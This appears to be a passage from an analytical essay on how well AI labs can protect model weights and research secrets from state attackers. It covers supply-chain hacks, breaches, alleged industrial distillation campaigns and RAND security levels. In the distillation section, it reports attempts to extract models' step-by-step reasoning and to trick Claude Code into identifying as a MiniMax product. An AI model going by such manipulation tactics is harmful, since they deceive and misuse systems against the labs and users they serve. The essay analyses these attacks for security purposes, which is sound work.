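On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on companies around him: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies investing. No court has tested either account. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, according to Associated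 Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Two attempts on OpenAI's staff

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The public learned of this more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

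*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public, because the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the police either, because they did not believe the intruder had links to a foreign government.

The executives' judgment is a weak basis for ruling out a state. OpenAI then had a few hundred employees, and the FBI and the NSA were much better placed to recognise a foreign service's methods. The executives may well have been right, but by not reporting the break-in they gave up the best way to check. The New York Times also reported that Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

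Whoever the intruder was, the forum is a real case of algorithmic secrets leaking from a place where researchers talk about their work.

The clearest public example of suspected state hackers directly targeting a lab's staff is an attack that failed. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it believed to be based in China, had emailed its employees that year. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file that would have let them control the reader's computer. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the messages before they reached anyone's work inbox. Infected attachments are among the most ordinary hacking methods, so stopping one is almost no evidence of how the company would do against an OC5 operation.

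### Tampered packages

Axios is a free package that programs use to request data over the web. Programmers download it more than 100 million times a week, mostly from npm, a public code library. In late March 2026, hackers took over the npm account of one of its main developers and published two versions containing a backdoor, as SecurityWeek (*OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*) and other outlets reported.

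The tampered versions were online for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine. During that time, on 31 March, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one. The process helped sign OpenAI's programs for Apple computers, so it had access to the certificate that proves they come from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have passed off malicious software as ChatGPT's desktop app.

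OpenAI revoked the certificate and made users update their apps. It said it had found no evidence that the hackers had accessed users' data. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the hackers came close to accessing the model weights.

Google's threat researchers blamed a North Korean group they call UNC1069, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026). Çıtak (2026) describes the group as financially motivated. Tampering with a package this popular reaches a huge number of organisations, so the hackers probably weren't targeting OpenAI specifically. Still, this is the only case attributed to a named state in which the hackers' code ran inside a lab.

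As in SolarWinds, the victims installed the backdoor themselves because they trusted a supplier. The SolarWinds hackers then had months to choose among their victims and look around, whereas the developers of axios removed the tampered versions the same day. The axios case therefore confirms that attackers can get into a lab this way, but not how far a patient state could get once inside.

After the first incident, OpenAI tightened the protection of credentials in its software-building systems and began setting its tools to refuse packages published too recently, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). A one-day wait would have blocked a version that existed for three hours, but it would not have stopped SolarWinds' tampered updates, which went unnoticed for more than eight months. OpenAI published this account after a second tampered npm package, TanStack,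 forced it to replace certificates again within about two months of the first incident.

### Copying through the front door

The American government's most serious public accusation concerns distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the agency that helps protect American civilian networks) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

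The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have collected billions of tokens of answers from the American labs' main models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and trained their own models on them. The agencies call this the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. For example, they say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

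American labs don't sell to customers in China, so the companies allegedly went through intermediaries:

- They bought access from cloud providers and from resellers whose systems hide who the customer is.
- They used a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations".
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

If a lab blocked one of these routes, software automatically switched to another. The companies also tried to get the models to reveal their step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer, and checked the answers for signs that a lab was deliberately spoiling them. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

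The agencies write only that the distillation by some of China's best-known technology companies happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying that the government ordered, paid for or helped with it. In American intelligence reports, "likely" usually means a probability between 55% and 80%. China's commerce ministry issued its denial a month later in response to the sanctions over Ding, and it concerned stolen trade secrets, not distillation.

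Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. That list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and updated both models later, so it may have used the newer American models for an update, but the dates would still be wrong. The advisory also says that Moonshot exploited GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, which the labs can check against their own records, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

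If the accusation is broadly true, DeepSeek's success with few chips owes less to its own methods than it first seemed to. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the copied data would have cost to produce.

In distillation, the lab sends the data to a paying customer as answers. The customer breaks the lab's rules because of who they are and what they do with the answers. None of the cited operations worked this way. The hackers in SolarWinds, the Exchange attacks and the theft of Microsoft's signing key all got into systems that should have kept them out. In their summary, the agencies describe violations of terms of use but do not allege a break-in or the theft of weights.

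Even a lab at SL5 would be just as exposed while it sold access to its model. Limits on outgoing data would not help much, because ten billion tokens are only about 40 gigabytes of text. That is 1% of one day's traffic at a lab that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, and the companies had nearly two years to collect them.

The defences resemble a bank's measures against fraud. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, sharing information with other labs and cloud companies, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. With that last measure, an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

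Distillation is good evidence for the forecast that others will want what the labs have, but not for whether a lab could keep out an intruder. It may make theft less attractive, because a country that can copy much of a model's ability for the price of some subscriptions has less to gain from a $1 billion operation to steal the model file. But the copy is usually weaker than the original, so a state that needed the best model would still have a reason to steal it.

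### Claims that the spies are already inside

Some people believe that states have already broken into the labs. The best-known example is Marc Andreessen's assumption, quoted in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, that China downloads American labs' research and code every night. The only support he gave was that getting in would be easy, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. That suggests a state could have done it, but it isn't evidence that one has.

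Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, made a similar claim in October 2026 and put his confidence at 90%. He may know things that outsiders don't, but they can't judge how much weight to give his confidence without knowing what he saw.

Aschenbrenner had a little more evidence. He cited Ding's arrest and called it "probably just the tip of the iceberg", but the judge's ruling on the espionage counts has since weakened that example. No public evidence shows that his forecast of a major leak to China by mid-2026 came true, though a theft that nobody noticed would not appear in the public record.

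The evidence that AI labs are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that states have broken into them. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during a security test in September 2026, with help from Claude. If a small firm could reach that code, a state's hackers probably could too. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify this.

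The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against Andreessen's version. If China were getting all the American labs' research and code every night, its leading companies would have less need to send millions of questions through middlemen. But answers are useful training data even to someone who has the code. An intelligence service with access to a lab might also not share what it stole with companies like DeepSeek, since a Chinese model that used an unpublished American method would expose the operation.

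## Could a lab resist a top-tier state with more money or government help?

According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters's request for comment. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, not states.

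Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, the former official who announced the White House's count of SolarWinds victims in 2021, said the labs could do much more and that somebody should require them to.

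That same week, American officials had disclosed that the two labs could break some of the encryption that protects banking, communications and national security information. They said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, but according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data hoping to read it later, and a stolen copy of this work would help them do so. Reuters describes the labs' work as "discoveries", so a thief might need only a document rather than a terabyte of weights.

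### What Anthropic says it can withstand

Anthropic describes its own defences much as the Financial Times' sources do. It aimed its May 2025 protections at "non-state threat actors". That month it also changed a footnote in its safety policy. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from what the standard has to stop. The new one excludes all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state has compromised, so the standard no longer has to stop an ordinary employee who takes a foreign government's bribe.

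The company's August 2026 risk report describes a similar limit. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, says the protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading developer meets that higher bar. It has little reason to understate its own security, so that admission is believable. Its judgement of its competitors is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems.

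The report lists ten protections, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval before anyone touches the weights, physical login keys, a list of the only programs that may run, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several would have hindered the hackers in earlier cases. Physical keys make stolen passwords less useful, for example, and the second approval would hinder an employee acting alone. But Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the protections work.

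In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic has an internal model somewhat more capable than its best released one. He thinks the theft of this model would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still treats states as beyond the scope of its defences.

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the two leading labs had moved up by less than one level in almost three years, though they had spent more. According to Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024. This is only rough evidence that ordinary growth in spending won't get a lab to SL5, because his figure was a guess and each step up RAND's scale is harder than the last.

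Anthropic expects protection to get harder, for three reasons listed by rud.is. Labs keep adding computers from suppliers whose security varies. AI improves attackers' skills faster than defenders can adapt. As labs get better at stopping distillation and checking who their customers are, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. So blocking the middlemen who allegedly serve Chinese AI companies might give some of those companies' backers a new reason to pay for a break-in.

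### What SL4 and SL5 would ask of a lab

At SL3, software and staff rules can still provide much of a lab's protection. RAND adds hardware limits and extra layers of defence at SL4 and SL5 because it assumes that the attacker may have taken over some of the software or recruited some of the staff.

In 2024 RAND singled out three projects that labs should begin early, because they would take years:

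- physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold weights
- special hardware that stores the weights and gives out only the model's answers
- completely isolated networks for training and research

Ladish compares the special hardware to the security chip in a modern phone, which protects the secrets stored on it even if someone hacks the rest of the phone. An intruder who controlled the server around such hardware could query the model but couldn't copy it. When RAND wrote, nobody had built a version that could run a leading model, which is one reason RAND thought SL5 was then out of reach.

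Situational Awareness describes researchers at such a lab working in sealed rooms of the kind governments use for secret documents. They would need a second person's approval to run any code, could use very little outside software, and would accept intensive vetting, constant monitoring and restrictions on leaving for another job. Guards would protect the data centres as they do the most secure military bases. Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the machines that answer customers' questions, since a thief could take the weights from those too.

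That last demand conflicts most with a lab's business, because customers reach these machines through the internet. It is easier to meet for a model that the lab keeps to itself, like Anthropic's internal one. The lab could put such a model on an isolated network without losing sales, though its researchers would find it less convenient to use.

By 2026 Thiergart and colleagues had drafted an SL5 standard that turns RAND's outline into detailed requirements, but the draft doesn't show that a building or network meeting them would keep a state out. Ladish estimated up to five years of research, which would run to 2029 even if everyone had started when he spoke. Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet claim to stop sophisticated state attacks, which suggests that the labs still had a long way to go.

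### What it would cost in research speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, tightening controls on suppliers and limiting employees' access could slow the development of AI models. Researchers on an isolated network can't download a new package when they need one, the way OpenAI's automated process downloaded axios. Someone has to inspect the package and carry it in. Researchers who are allowed to see only their own part of a project can't help colleagues with other parts.

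Nobody has published a good measurement of how much security slows research. Aschenbrenner uses a 10% slowdown as an example and argues that a country is better off researching at 90% speed than losing its whole lead to theft. Suppose that an American lab is 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals and that a theft would wipe out the lead. If security slows the lab by 10% for a year, the lead shrinks to 10.8 months. If the chance of theft that year would otherwise be 50%, security still increases the lab's expected lead as long as it cuts that chance below about 44%, which fairly modest protection might do.

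But complete isolation might slow the work much more. With a 40% slowdown, the lead would shrink to 7.2 months, and the security would have to cut the chance of theft from 50% to below 17%. Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that the security succeeds, but a lab that accepted the delay and lost its weights anyway would be worse off than one that had done nothing.

A lab that is two months ahead of an American competitor would lose more than half of that lead in a year if it slowed down by 10% and the competitor didn't. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each lab gains by neglecting security even though they would all be better off if none of them did. He also argues that labs would suffer less by tightening security gradually than by waiting for the government to impose everything at once in an emergency.

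thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes a real example of this problem. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the standard. But the policy doesn't clearly commit Anthropic to doing this if its competitors don't.

### Could money be enough?

Ladish is the most hopeful of the writers who have stated a clear position. His 2024 talk was more confident than the comments under his 2022 post with Heim. In the talk, he said the problem needed no new fundamental science and was one of the most tractable in AI safety. He guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of a lab's total budget.

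He doesn't think companies will spend that much by themselves. He thinks ordinary commercial incentives might take a lab to SL3 and some labs to SL4, but hardly any to SL5, because a lab that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. Outside funding, or a law requiring every lab to pay, would remove that obstacle.

Aschenbrenner is more pessimistic, because his unnamed expert thought that even a complete private crash programme would probably fail. He gives neither the expert's reasoning nor an exact probability, so readers can't tell whether the expert had in mind a few months' work or ten years'. The timescale matters because a crash programme is by definition hurried.

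The trading firms Aschenbrenner cites, such as Jane Street, are a good comparison for labs protecting algorithmic secrets. They suggest that a company can keep a valuable idea secret for years when few people know it and those people earn a lot by staying. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Nevo's calculation about insiders shows why keeping the number that small would help.

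But Jane Street had trouble with departing staff. In April 2024, two months before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, it sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, alleging that the traders had taken a strategy that earned Jane Street about $1 billion in a year. The parties settled that December without a trial, so no court decided whether the claim was true. Competitors also try to recruit AI labs' staff. Friends told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs.

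Trading firms mostly have to worry about competitors, whom they can sue. There is no public evidence that an intelligence service has ever made a trading strategy one of its top priorities. A firm would also tend to notice a theft, because its profits would fall once a rival used the same strategy, whereas a stolen model works just as well for its owner as before. So trading firms are evidence that a lab could cut its leaks a great deal at fairly low cost, but they provide little evidence about whether it could resist OC5 operations.

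### What a government could add

The strongest reason to want government help is that a lab can't easily find out whether its defences would stop a state. Companies normally hire testers to attack them, but Ladish points out that the best state hackers are far better than the best testers and can do things that would be illegal for a private firm. They can place a spy among the staff or break into a supplier the lab doesn't own. An agency such as the NSA could run tests closer to a real operation. It could also tell a lab what foreign services are currently trying, which is why Rosen wants labs to have access to classified threat assessments.

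A government can also threaten leakers with longer prison sentences. Linwei Ding got less than a year for taking Google's trade secrets, whereas Harold Martin, who took NSA material home for about two decades, got nine years in 2019. Their crimes were different, but the law also protected the material they took differently. The threat of prison doesn't always deter people, though. Martin took the material even though he had been vetted by the government and knew the penalties.

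Ladish adds that data centres need armed guards, since a thief who can walk in and take the hard drives doesn't need to hack them. Companies can hire guards, but they can't hire an army to respond if another state sends soldiers. He would also concentrate the most dangerous work in fewer places. Small risks at several labs add up, just as the risks from repeated attempts on one lab do. A single project would be safer if its risk stayed below the combined risk of the separate labs, even with every foreign intelligence service targeting it.

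None of this necessarily requires the state to take over the labs. A government could require a certain level of security, as Neuberger suggests, or lend its testers and share intelligence, as Rosen suggests. Ladish wants a partnership but isn't sure what form it should take. He thinks the best defensive engineers work at technology companies, bureaucracy and low pay would hamper a purely government effort, and exclusive government control of such a powerful technology would be dangerous. Aschenbrenner's government project would solve more of the problem but also run more of these risks.

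### How well do governments protect their own secrets?

Governments have often lost things they badly wanted to keep. In Ladish's example, China stole some of the designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and using them to get into others. He says the American government had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. A government AI project would also need chips, buildings, software and contractors, so it would have the same weakness unless it controlled its suppliers much more strictly.

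The theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, is worse in one respect, because the stolen files came from the vetting system that people now want to extend to the labs. Applicants for a security clearance have to tell the government about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish says the forms contain everything a blackmailer would want. So Chinese intelligence may have learned which officials were vulnerable from files the government collected to find that out. A lab whose staff went through the same process would also depend on the government to keep its employees' secrets.

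The CIA kept its own personnel records elsewhere. Ladish says this still didn't protect officers posing as diplomats, because anyone who compared the stolen files with a list of embassy staff could see whose records were missing. He says the United States had to withdraw officers from posts around the world, but press reports at the time described only a precautionary withdrawal of some officers from the embassy in Beijing.

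The office's defences fell short of the best the government could do. A 2016 congressional investigation blamed its leaders for ignoring years of warnings and for being slow to require two-step logins. Like Microsoft in 2023, it had valuable data and poor security habits. The breach is good evidence against handing a lab's security to whichever agency is available, but it shows little about what the government's best defenders could do.

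In December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were probably behind several recent intrusions into American government systems, including sensitive networks that the FBI and CIA use. A Greek summary of the story, Dnews' *NYT*, lists an intelligence analysis system, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. The article says that it isn't clear how significant the breaches were and that the hackers may not have got far. The crime center is also a database that police forces across the country consult, so it can't be as closed as a store of model weights.

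The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer to help defenders. According to Hindustan Times, the tool typically tries known, unpatched flaws against many targets in quick succession. If the hackers got in that way, the agencies had failed at ordinary maintenance, which RAND expects even at its lower security levels. Officials and experts found it unusual that so many intrusions had succeeded at once, and suspected that AI had made them easier.

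Governments also struggle to find intruders quickly. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025) reports a warning from American and Canadian agencies that Chinese-linked hackers had put malicious software in government services and technology companies. The hackers kept their access to one company from April 2024 until at least September 2025, long enough to copy a one-terabyte model at least five times at 1 megabit a second. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation.

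These cases weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that only the government has the necessary know-how, though he admits that its own record isn't perfect. But most of the breached systems were ordinary networks with many users, whereas a special project would have a few hundred vetted people and no internet connection. The closest precedents are the systems that hold a government's best-kept secrets, where successful protection leaves no public trace. The Shadow Brokers' theft of the NSA's tools shows that even that part of government can lose small files. No comparable public case involves a file as large as a leading model.

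### Treaties and threats

Some people, including the 2022 commenter who despaired of protecting source code, have concluded that states have to restrain each other through treaties or threats.

One agreement of this kind already exists. In September 2015, a few months after the personnel theft became public, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. FireEye then reported a sharp fall in Chinese break-ins at companies, though it dated the start of the decline to 2014, before the agreement. In 2018 Rob Joyce, an NSA official, said China was violating the agreement. The agreement also doesn't cover ordinary spying for national security, and a state could easily give that as its reason for stealing an AI model.

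Punishing states for hacks has a poor record too. The United States sanctioned Russia over SolarWinds in April 2021, and the Russian agency behind that hack was reading Microsoft executives' email by the end of 2023.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They also want stronger security at the labs, mainly to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states.

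Their argument depends on sabotage being relatively easy, and no lab's security can stop a missile. Bombing a data centre doesn't give the attacker a copy of the model, but a state that couldn't steal a lab's weights could still destroy the machines that hold them, so this kind of deterrence works whether or not labs can resist theft. SL5 could complicate this deterrence, because rivals would need to know what a lab was building before they could decide whether to attack it, and a lab that nobody could spy on might alarm them more than one that leaked.
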